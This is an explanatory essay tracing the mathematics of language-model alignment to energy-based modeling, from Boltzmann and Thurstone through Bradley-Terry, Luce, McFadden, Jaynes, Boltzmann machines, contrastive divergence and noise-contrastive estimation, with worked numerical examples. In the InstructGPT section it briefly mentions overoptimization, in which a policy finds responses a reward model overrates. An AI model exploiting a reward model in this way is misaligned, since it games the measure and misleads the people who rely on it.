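# Alignment as energy-based modeling: the history and the limits of an inherited mathematics

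## Energies, partition functions and language-model policies

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that its responses fit what people want. Many common methods aim to give each response the same target probability, which is the probability a fixed earlier model gives it, multiplied by an exponential of its reward (a number for how good the response is) and divided by a sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down the core of this formula in 1868 in his work on gases, and machine-learning researchers later built energy-based models on it. Unlike language models, energy-based models score whole outputs and define probabilities only up to the normalizing sum.

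### How a language model gives a response a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network outputs one real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a special end token.

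The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a response consists of two words and the end token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn. The response then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one because each step's distribution does, as Parshakova and colleagues noted in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019). The only condition is that generation must end. Aboulalaâ points out that a model that might run forever loses part of its probability to infinite strings. A length limit with a compulsory end token prevents this.

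Parshakova and colleagues also describe language models in the terms of reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In alignment work, "policy" therefore means the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

### Energies and the Boltzmann distribution

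An energy-based model starts from the complete output. An energy function E gives every possible output a number, low for good outputs and high for bad ones. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define the model's probabilities by

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E(y′)) over every possible output y′. A distribution of this shape is a Boltzmann distribution. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses the term "globally normalized" for such a model of text, because a single division over all strings does the normalizing. An autoregressive model is locally normalized: it divides once per token.

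Work on alignment usually reverses the sign and speaks of reward, which is negative energy. Adding a prompt x and a temperature T, a positive number that controls how sharply probability follows reward, gives

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / T) / Z(x)

The partition function now depends on the prompt, since each prompt has its own responses and rewards to sum over.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and their sum, Z, is about 11.11. Dividing each exponential by Z gives the probabilities in the third column.

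| Response | Reward | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Lowering the temperature moves probability toward the best response, C, which has nearly all of it when the temperature is near zero. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of the three responses closer to equal.

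The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. If all three rewards rise by 10, Z at temperature 1 goes from 11.11 to about 244,655, but the probabilities do not change. A distribution therefore determines the rewards only up to an additive constant, which can differ for each prompt. Logits, too, are determined only up to a constant.

Among all distributions over the three responses, the Boltzmann distribution also maximizes expected reward plus T times entropy. Entropy, the average of minus the log-probability, measures how spread out a distribution is. At temperature 1, always choosing C scores 2, with zero entropy, and choosing uniformly scores 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The Boltzmann distribution has an expected reward of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 2.41, which is the maximum and equals the logarithm of the partition function Z. This logarithm therefore measures how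 much reward is available, and it is higher when several responses are good.

Energies can also be added, a convenient property that Dai and Du emphasize. Summing two energy functions multiplies the corresponding unnormalized distributions, so an output needs reasonably low energy under both to remain probable. Their example combines an energy for plausible robot movements with energies for reaching a destination and avoiding obstacles. However, the normalizing sum must be recomputed after each combination.

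### The size of the sum

The sum is quick to compute for three responses but infeasible for all possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹. A machine that had added a billion billion terms every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Shorter outputs hardly help. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 and continuations of only 40 tokens, which still leaves about 10¹⁸⁸ terms.

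An autoregressive model of the same 100-token response needs 100 sums of 50,000 terms each, or five million terms in all. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) state that the computation required for the sequence-level sum grows exponentially with the length of the response, while the computation for the token-level sums grows linearly.

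One can compare two responses without Z, because Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. At temperature 1, for example, C is e times as probable as B, whatever else is on the list. But one needs Z to state the probability of a single response, or to draw responses directly in the right proportions. The usual substitute for direct drawing is Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that start from some output and alter it step by step, using only probability ratios. Blondel and colleagues observe that these samplers are hard to run in parallel and that in practice nobody runs them to convergence.

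Where normalization takes place affects the resulting distribution as well as the amount of computation. A chatbot's temperature setting divides the logits at each token, before the softmax. Karan and Du showed in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) that lowering it does not produce the distribution one gets by cooling whole responses. Suppose a model produces the two-token responses "ab", "ba" and "bb" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Cooling whole responses to temperature 0.5 means squaring these probabilities and dividing each square by the sum of the squares, which raises "ab", the most probable response, to 0.47. Cooling token by token starts with the first token, which is "a" with probability 0.4 and "b" with probability 0.6. The same calculation reduces "a" to 0.31, and since "b" always follows "a", the response "ab" also falls to 0.31 and becomes the least probable of the three.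 *Power-SMC* (2026), a paper on sampling from the cooled sequence distribution, attributes the difference to normalization, which happens at every token in one procedure and only once, over complete sequences, in the other.

### KL divergence

Alignment methods also need a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

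KL(P ‖ Q) = the sum over y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Exchanging P and Q changes its value, sometimes drastically, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, if P is the Boltzmann distribution over A, B and C at temperature 1, and Q always gives C, then KL(Q ‖ P) is log(1/0.67), about 0.41. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite, because P sometimes gives A or B and Q never does.

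When training adjusts a distribution q while another, p, stays fixed, KL(p ‖ q) is called the forward divergence and KL(q ‖ p) the reverse. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the usual rule of thumb for a q that is not flexible enough to match p. Forward KL tends to make q cover everything that p does, while reverse KL often makes it settle on some of p's peaks and neglect the others.

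Language-model training uses both directions of KL divergence. Pretraining minimizes the forward KL from the distribution of the training text to the model, which Aboulalaâ shows is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the text. The usual alignment penalty is a reverse KL, from the policy to a fixed model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, explains that the forward direction penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to responses that the fixed model supports, while the reverse direction discourages responses to which the fixed model gives low probability. A policy can therefore drop many of the fixed model's responses and incur only a small reverse penalty. If it keeps only half of the fixed model's probability, with the relative proportions inside that half unchanged, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. If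 it keeps one percent in the same way, the divergence is about 4.6. In the paper's comparison on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, the reverse direction worked better, probably because the forward one kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. This result covers one small model and one kind of task, so it does not settle which direction suits open-ended conversation.

Reverse KL is also practical to estimate. It is an average over the policy's own responses, so one can sample responses from the policy and average the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model, each computed as a sum over tokens. This works because both models are normalized. If either were an energy-based model, the estimate would include an unknown log Z.

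### The usual pipeline

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then wanders off to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The standard remedy follows Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on demonstrations that human labelers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning. Labelers then ranked sets of four to nine responses to a prompt, across some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on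 the resulting pairs, so that the difference between two rewards gives the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. Finally they trained the policy by reinforcement learning to maximize

the average over the policy's responses of r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the reference model, a fixed model that the policy is penalized for departing from. In InstructGPT it was the supervised model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the reverse KL divergence, and β is its weight. When β is small, the reward dominates. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimization, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model scores higher than people would.

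Comparisons in this pipeline determine only the differences between rewards, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. Lambert's book, in its November 2026 version, treats the procedure as one part of a longer post-training process that also includes further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

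### Unnormalized formulas, normalized models

If the last step could produce any distribution, the best one would be the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model by the exponential of reward over β and is an energy-based model. Blondel and colleagues call this a paradox, because if we already have a formula for the optimum, it is not obvious why anyone should train a policy. Their answer is that sampling from the formula is generally intractable because there are too many possible strings, as the count of 100-token strings shows. The purpose of training is to find an autoregressive model that comes close to the tilted distribution.

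The mathematics of energy-based modeling was developed for people who had scores but no practical way to normalize them. Alignment applies it to language models, which are already normalized at every token. Neither the policy nor the reference model has an unknown normalizer, but the target distribution still needs the partition function Z(x), because multiplying the reference model by an exponentiated reward undoes its normalization. The general theory lets one pick the base distribution for convenience, whereas in alignment it is a large trained model whose tendencies the optimum inherits. The formula for the optimum also assumes a search over all possible distributions, while training searches only those that one network can express. Aboulalaâ makes the corresponding point about pretraining, where the true distribution of the language generally lies outside the set that the network can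 represent, so even ideal training would reach only the member of that set nearest in forward KL.

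## 1927 to 1985: choice models and Boltzmann machines

Between 1927 and 1985, psychologists, statisticians, economists and computer scientists arrived at Boltzmann's exponential rule for their own reasons. The psychologists wanted to measure how good something seems to a person who cannot put a number on it, which is the same problem that reward models address.

### Inconsistent judges

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer compares the specimens two at a time, many times over, and does not always give the same answer about the same pair. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next. He defined his scale so that the impressions of each specimen follow a normal distribution, and he took the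 most common impression as its score. On each occasion the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression. In the simplest version, the impressions of all specimens vary independently and by the same amount, and the distance between two scores is

S₁ − S₂ = √2 × x₁₂

Here x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments favoring specimen 1, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. If the observer prefers specimen 1 in 76% of comparisons, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the scores differ by one unit, which is the standard deviation of the impressions.

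The noise in this account is one person's inconsistency. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone added that there is no objective criterion for whether a judgment is correct, so the proportions count similar judgments, not correct ones. To extend the account from one observer to a group in which each person judges once, he also had to assume that impressions are normally distributed across people. He thought this assumption was safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Alignment data usually come from groups of labelers, so their noise includes disagreement between people.

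The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a different formula in 1929, in work on tournaments. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, he gave each competitor i a positive "playing strength" γᵢ and set

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized this model in 1952, and it now carries their names. Taste tests and sports are typical applications. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score u, the formula becomes

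P(i beats j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, so the log-odds of a win equal that difference. If responses A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2, then C beats B with probability 0.73 and beats A with probability 0.88.

Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve are hard to tell apart except at the extremes. Suppose both models are set so that the stronger item wins 76% of comparisons at a certain gap in scores. At twice that gap, the normal model predicts 92% and the logistic model 91%. At four times the gap, the weaker item wins about one comparison in 420 under the normal model and one in 100 under the logistic.

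Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that at the maximum-likelihood strengths, each competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number, provided the pattern of wins and losses allows finite strengths. Describing each competitor with one number also restricts the model strongly. Ten competitors form 45 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the model has only nine free parameters. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case that no set of strengths can reproduce, because each option beats one of the others and loses to the other.

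### Luce's choice axiom

Bradley and Terry's formula covers choices between two options. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated his choice axiom, which implies both that formula and its extension to any number of options. Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

To derive the formula, assume that every option has some chance of being chosen, and pick one option, a, as a standard. Define the strength v(i) of any option i as the odds of choosing i over a, so that v(a) = 1. By the axiom these odds are the same in every set S that contains both, which means that P(i | S) = v(i) × P(a | S). The probabilities in S add up to one, so P(a | S) is one divided by the sum of the strengths, and

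P(i | S) = v(i) / (the sum of v(j) over all j in S)

If S does not contain a, adding it leaves the odds among the other options unchanged, so the formula still holds. Setting v(i) = exp(u(i)) turns the formula into the softmax, and with two options it is the Bradley-Terry model.

The exponential in this derivation is only notation, since any positive number can be written as an exponential. Luce's axiom implies that one number per option is enough to determine the choice probabilities for every menu. It restricts those probabilities directly, without modeling noise, and leaves open where the randomness comes from.

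The axiom gives poor predictions when some options are near-copies of each other. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus. A bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. One would expect the two buses to share the old bus's half, but under the axiom the car, blue bus and red bus each get a third. Boltzmann distributions over text behave the same way, because the partition function cancels from the odds between any two responses. If the list A, B, C gains a reworded copy of C with the same reward, the probability of choosing either version of C is 0.80, up from 0.67 for C alone.

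### What the researcher cannot see

The economist Daniel McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, derived the same formula from people who always choose what they like best. A household's utility for dwelling i is

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where V depends on attributes that the researcher has recorded, such as price and travel time, and ε on everything else that matters to the household. The household picks the dwelling with the highest U, but the researcher can only give probabilities. Writing in Access Magazine, McFadden traced the approach to Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, and described the probabilities as the result of differences in taste across a population. The noise in his account stands for what the researcher does not know, and a household may be perfectly consistent.

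The formula follows if the noise terms are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Option i wins with utility t if Uᵢ equals t and every other utility is lower. Multiplying the density of the one event by the probability of the other, and integrating over t, gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(Vᵢ − t) × exp(−e^(−t) × Z) dt = exp(Vᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(Vⱼ) over all options. The substitution s = e^(−t) reduces the integral to that of exp(−sZ) from zero to infinity, which is 1/Z. For pairs, other noise distributions also produce the logistic rule. With three or more options, only the Gumbel does so among independent noise terms of the same shape, so pairwise comparisons alone cannot show that the noise is Gumbel.

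In this derivation, the logarithm of the partition function Z is, up to a constant, the average utility of the chosen option. The lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) show that the highest utility also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Z, so its average is log Z plus Euler's constant, about 0.58. For A, B and C, log Z is 2.41, and the chosen option has an average utility of 2.98. McFadden used the logarithm of a sum like Z, which he called the inclusive value, to represent how attractive a whole community of dwellings is. To handle near-copies, he let the noise terms of similar dwellings be correlated. At the extreme, a household treats two equally good dwellings of the same type as a single option when it compares them with a third.

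### Knowing only an average

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) argued that when we know only certain averages, we should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that match them. He chose it because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", whereas any other choice would assume something we do not know.

Suppose that the known quantity is the average reward, a. We want the probabilities p(y) that maximize the entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), subject to two constraints: Σ p(y) = 1 and Σ p(y) r(y) = a. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective with a weight:

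L = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + λ (Σ p(y) r(y) − a) + μ (Σ p(y) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

−log p(y) − 1 + λ r(y) + μ = 0

so p(y) is proportional to exp(λ r(y)), and the constraint that probabilities sum to one makes the constant 1/Z. Entropy is a concave function, so this is the maximum. The result is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature 1/λ, and the required average determines λ. For A, B and C, an average of 1 gives λ = 0 and equal probabilities, an average of 1.58 gives λ = 1, and an average of 1.85 gives λ = 2. These last two are the distributions at temperatures 1 and 0.5.

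Jaynes concluded that the rules of statistical mechanics hold as rules of inference, independently of any physical argument or experiment. The estimates they produce are the best that the available information allows, even if an experiment contradicts them. His argument therefore does not guarantee that the world follows an exponential distribution.

The exponential form also depends on using Shannon entropy. Dai and Du show that other measures of spread lead to other families of distributions, some with power-law tails. They also point out that maximizing entropy is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. If a base distribution p₀ replaces the uniform one, the same derivation gives p₀(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, which has the form of the tilted distribution in alignment.

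The Bradley-Terry model of tournaments is also a maximum entropy model. Fang and colleagues note that it has the highest total entropy over pairs among all assignments of win probabilities with given average scores for the competitors.

### From Hopfield networks to Boltzmann machines

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of units that are each on (s = 1) or off (s = 0), with connections of equal strength in both directions. Every overall state of the network has an energy,

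E(s) = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ θᵢ sᵢ

where the first sum runs over pairs of units, wᵢⱼ is the strength of a connection and θᵢ is a threshold. A positive connection lowers the energy when both of its units are on. If each unit in turn switches to whichever state has the lower energy, the network settles in a local minimum. Hopfield used these minima as memories, so that a network starting near a stored pattern would fall into it.

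Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, had tasks such as interpreting an image in mind, where the best interpretation violates the fewest constraints and local minima are a nuisance. They made the units random. A unit turns on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE / T))

where ΔE is the energy the network saves by having the unit on. This is the logistic rule again, with "on" and "off" in the place of two competitors. After running for long enough, the network visits its overall states with Boltzmann probabilities. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, had already used the name "Boltzmann machine" for the design.

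The 1985 paper also gave a way to learn the connections from examples. Visible units represent the data, and hidden units help capture patterns that connections between pairs of visible units cannot express, such as a rule that an even number of three units must be on. Training aims to make the network, when running freely, produce each visible pattern as often as it occurs in the data. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch by the forward KL divergence, as in language-model pretraining.

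### The two-term gradient

To see how a connection should change, take a network without hidden units at temperature 1 and ignore the thresholds. The log-probability of a state is

log p(s) = Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − log Z

The derivative of the sum with respect to wᵢⱼ is sᵢsⱼ, which equals one when both units are on. The derivative of log Z is

(1/Z) Σ s′ᵢ s′ⱼ exp(−E(s′)) = Σ p(s′) s′ᵢ s′ⱼ

where the sums run over all states s′ of the network. This is how often both units are on when the network runs freely. Averaging over the data gives the gradient of the log-likelihood:

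(average of sᵢsⱼ under the data) − (average of sᵢsⱼ under the model)

The connection grows if the two units are on together more often in the data than in the model, and shrinks if less often. With hidden units, the data average also covers the states the hidden units take when the visible units are fixed at their values in the data. For any other energy-based model, the derivative of the reward replaces sᵢsⱼ.

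Suppose A, B and C each have an adjustable reward and current probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while the data contain them in proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient for each reward is the proportion in the data minus the current probability, which is 0.11 for A, 0.26 for B and −0.37 for C. Learning raises the rewards of A and B and lowers that of C until the probabilities match the data, much as fitting a Bradley-Terry model matches expected wins to actual wins.

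The data average is easy to compute when there are no hidden units, because it only requires counting. The model average is a sum over every state the network could be in. One of the networks in the 1985 paper had 90 units, so it had about 10²⁷ states. Ackley and colleagues estimated the average by sampling, which meant running the network until it reached equilibrium. They began each run at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, a procedure called annealing. Each update to the connections changes the model's distribution, so the sampling has to start again.

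The tests by Ackley and colleagues show how much computation learning required. In the smallest, two groups of four visible units had to communicate through two hidden units, so each of four patterns needed a different two-bit code. The network found a solution in all 250 trials, after a median of 110 learning cycles. In this test, each cycle used 16 annealings, half with the visible units fixed and half without, so learning four patterns typically took about 1,760 annealings. With eight patterns and three hidden units, the network found all eight codes in 16 of 20 trials, and the median of 1,570 cycles corresponds to about 50,000 annealings. The 90-unit network, with 40 patterns, reached 98.6% accuracy at completing a pattern from half of it. Ackley and colleagues themselves called the algorithm very slow. Later methods reduce the computation needed to estimate the model average. For example,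 contrastive divergence runs short chains from the data, and Salakhutdinov and Hinton's *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines* uses persistent Markov chains.

Pretraining a language model uses a gradient of the same form at every token. The derivative with respect to a token's logit is one if the token occurred, or zero if it didn't, minus the probability the model gave it. The model average covers only the vocabulary in this case, so a computer can calculate it exactly.

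The 1985 paper also includes a version with inputs and outputs. The data fix the input units in both phases, while the output and hidden units run freely in the phase that estimates the model average, and the gradient has the same form as before. Alignment requires this conditional version, with a prompt as the input and a response as the output.

### Three kinds of temperature

A physicist can measure the temperature of a gas with a thermometer, without knowing the probabilities of its states, but a researcher with only choice data has no separate way to measure the noise. If a judge who prefers the better of two specimens 76% of the time becomes twice as erratic, the figure falls to about 64% and the fitted gap between the scores halves, although the specimens are the same. Thurstone therefore used the judge's variability as his unit. In McFadden's model, the noise shrinks when the researcher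 records more of what matters to the household.

Ackley and colleagues described T as "a parameter that acts like temperature" and chose its value themselves. They collected their statistics at a temperature of 10, but dividing every weight by ten and running the network at temperature 1 would have given the same distribution.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the scale of its rewards depends on how inconsistent the labelers are and how much they disagree. The designers of the training run then choose β, which divides those rewards. If labelers prefer one response to another 76% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by about 1.15. The tilted distribution then multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by about 3 if β is 1, and by about 100,000 if β is 0.1.

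## 2002 to 2022: training energy models without the partition function

The learning rule for Boltzmann machines needs an average over the model's own distribution, which Ackley and colleagues could estimate only with long sampling runs. Later researchers found ways to train energy-based models without those runs. Dai and Du observe that these methods are all contrastive, meaning that each raises the reward of the data and lowers the reward of some other outputs. The choice of those other outputs determines how much computation training takes and whether it yields a value for the partition function Z.

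### Contrastive divergence

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, cut the sampling to a single step. The method is easiest to follow in a restricted Boltzmann machine, where connections run only between visible and hidden units, so that one can sample a whole layer at once given the other. Training takes an example from the data, samples the hidden units, and then samples new visible units from those. This reconstruction takes the place of a sample from the model. If r is the reward of a visible pattern, each parameter θ changes in proportion to

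(average of ∂r/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂r/∂θ over the reconstructions)

This saves time and makes the gradient less noisy. Samples from a long run come from all over the model's distribution, whereas a reconstruction usually resembles the example it started from, so subtracting their contributions to the gradient cancels much of the noise. Hinton compared the effect to using matched pairs in a clinical trial.

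The rule approximately minimizes what Hinton named the contrastive divergence,

KL(P₀ ‖ P∞) − KL(P₁ ‖ P∞)

where P₀ is the distribution of the data, P₁ that of the reconstructions, and P∞ the model's own distribution, which the sampling chain would reach if it ran forever. Minimizing the first divergence alone would be maximum likelihood. The intractable model average appears in the gradients of both divergences and cancels. This leaves the rule above plus one more term, which arises because a change in the parameters also changes the reconstructions. Hinton left this term out because it is hard to compute. He checked the omission on random networks small enough for exact calculation, with eight visible and four hidden units. A single update almost always reduced the contrastive divergence, and it lowered the likelihood of the data in only two of 1,000 networks. These tests don't show where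 a long series of updates ends up.

The short chains also introduce a bias, because training corrects the model only near the data. Suppose four outputs A, B, C and D have equal rewards, and the data are half A and half B. The chain moves freely between A and B, and between C and D, but almost never crosses from one pair to the other. The reconstructions are also half A and half B, so the update is zero, although the model gives half its probability to C and D. The exact gradient would be 0.25 for A and B and −0.25 for C and D. Hinton acknowledged that a slow chain can make the contrastive divergence small while the model is still far from the data. He recommended measures such as weight decay, which keeps the connections weak enough for the chain to move around. Occasional long runs can also find distant outputs with too much probability.

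In one application, Hinton trained a separate model for each handwritten digit. Each model had its own unknown Z, so their scores for an image were not directly comparable. He therefore trained a logistic classifier on the scores, with an adjustable constant for each digit that could compensate for the unknown log Z. The classifier got 1.1% of 2,750 test images wrong, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because he used the same images to choose the network's design.

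### When a ranking of energies is enough

In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) argued that many tasks, such as digit recognition, only require picking the right answer. If a robot must steer left or right, the correct choice needs the lowest energy, but how much higher the other energies are doesn't matter. Computing the partition function Z means summing over every wrong answer as well, and LeCun and colleagues wrote on a slide, "There are too many bad answers!" They advised against probabilistic modeling wherever the application does not require it.

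Training still needs a contrast, because a method that only lowers the energy of correct answers can end with all answers at the same energy. One of the losses in the tutorial, the log loss, compares the correct answer y⁺ with the wrong answer y⁻ that currently has the lowest energy. In terms of reward, it is

log(1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

The log loss is minus the log-probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ in a Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the usual loss for training a reward model on labelers' comparisons. LeCun and colleagues note that the full likelihood loss reduces to the log loss when only two answers are possible. With more answers, the likelihood loss lowers the reward of each wrong answer in proportion to its probability, while the log loss lowers the reward of only one.

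LeCun and colleagues also acknowledge in the tutorial that energies trained this way are in arbitrary units. One therefore cannot simply add the energies of two separately trained models, and differences between energies do not give likelihood ratios. The only consistent way to calibrate the energies is to turn them into a normalized distribution, and LeCun and colleagues had no objection to doing so where the normalizing sum, Z, is practical to compute. Their example of a commercial system, a bank check reader, used the full likelihood loss because dynamic programming could compute its Z.

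Alignment methods that exponentiate the reward depend on how far apart the rewards are, as well as on their order. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 1 and 5, but at temperature 1 the probability of C is 0.67 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) introduced a way to fit a calibrated model, including its normalizing constant, without computing the sum that defines that constant. The method, known as NCE, trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. They developed the theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012).

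Suppose we mix samples from the data with samples from a noise distribution, using ν noise samples for each data sample. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given sample y came from the data is

P(data | y) = p_data(y) / (p_data(y) + ν p_noise(y))

and the log-odds are

log p_data(y) − log p_noise(y) − log ν

If we know the noise distribution, a classifier that gives the right log-odds therefore also gives us p_data(y).

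NCE builds the model into the classifier. It writes the model's log-probability as r(y) + c, where c is an ordinary adjustable number that stands in for −log Z, and sets the classifier's log-odds to

G(y) = r(y) + c − log p_noise(y) − log ν

The classifier's probability that y is data is h(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−G(y))). Training maximizes the usual log-likelihood for classification,

J = Σ p_data(y) log h(y) + ν Σ p_noise(y) log(1 − h(y))

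in which averages over samples take the place of the two sums.

To find the maximum, suppose first that the reward of each output is freely adjustable, and write p_model(y) for exp(r(y) + c). The derivative of J with respect to r(y) is

p_data(y) (1 − h(y)) − ν p_noise(y) h(y) = w(y) × (p_data(y) − p_model(y))

where w(y) = ν p_noise(y) / (p_model(y) + ν p_noise(y)). Wherever the noise has positive probability, the derivative is zero only if p_model(y) = p_data(y). Nothing in the procedure forces the model to sum to one, but at the maximum it equals a distribution that does, and so c equals −log Z.

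Maximum likelihood cannot fit c in this way, because the log-likelihood would be the average of r(y) + c over the data, which grows without limit as c increases. In NCE, increasing c also increases the probability the classifier assigns to noise samples being data, so J falls if c is too high.

Suppose the data contain A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the noise is uniform, with one noise sample per data sample.

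| Response | Data | Noise | Best P(data) | Log-odds | Noise × exp(log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.375 | −0.51 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.600 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.474 | −0.11 | 0.30 |

If we fix the reward of A at zero, the fitted rewards of B and C are 0.92 and 0.41, and c is −1.61. The exponentials of the three rewards are 1, 2.5 and 1.5, so Z is 5 and log Z is 1.61, which equals −c. If we didn't fix one reward, we could add a constant to all three and subtract it from c without changing the fit.

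For freely adjustable rewards, the Boltzmann machine's gradient is p_data(y) − p_model(y), and the derivative of J is this difference multiplied by the weight w(y). As the number of noise samples grows, the weight approaches one everywhere. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that, in this limit, NCE is as accurate as maximum likelihood for normalized models, whatever the noise distribution. When the noise has the same distribution as the data, the squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood at ν = 1 and 1.1 times at ν = 10.

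NCE is guaranteed to find the right model only under several conditions. The noise density must be known, because it appears in the log-odds. The noise must also cover the data. If the noise never produces C, any C must be data whatever its reward, so the reward of C has no effect on J and training cannot determine that reward.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen also assume that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution. If no setting does, c need not equal −log Z. Suppose the model can only give A, B and C the same reward, and the noise contains them in proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With one noise sample per data sample, the best fit for the data above gives each response a value of about 0.28, and these values sum to 0.85. With uniform noise, they would sum to one.

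Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommended noise that is easy to sample, has a computable density, and resembles the data in some respect. A pretrained language model meets these requirements for text, and Deng and colleagues used one as the noise for their residual energy-based models.

### A partition function for every context

NCE as first stated fits one distribution with one Z, but predicting the next word requires a separate Z(x) for each context x. The direct extension gives every context its own constant, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word contexts. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) recounts that Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh, who brought NCE to neural language models in 2012, acknowledged this difficulty and set all the constants to zero. They reported that this worked well but gave no justification.

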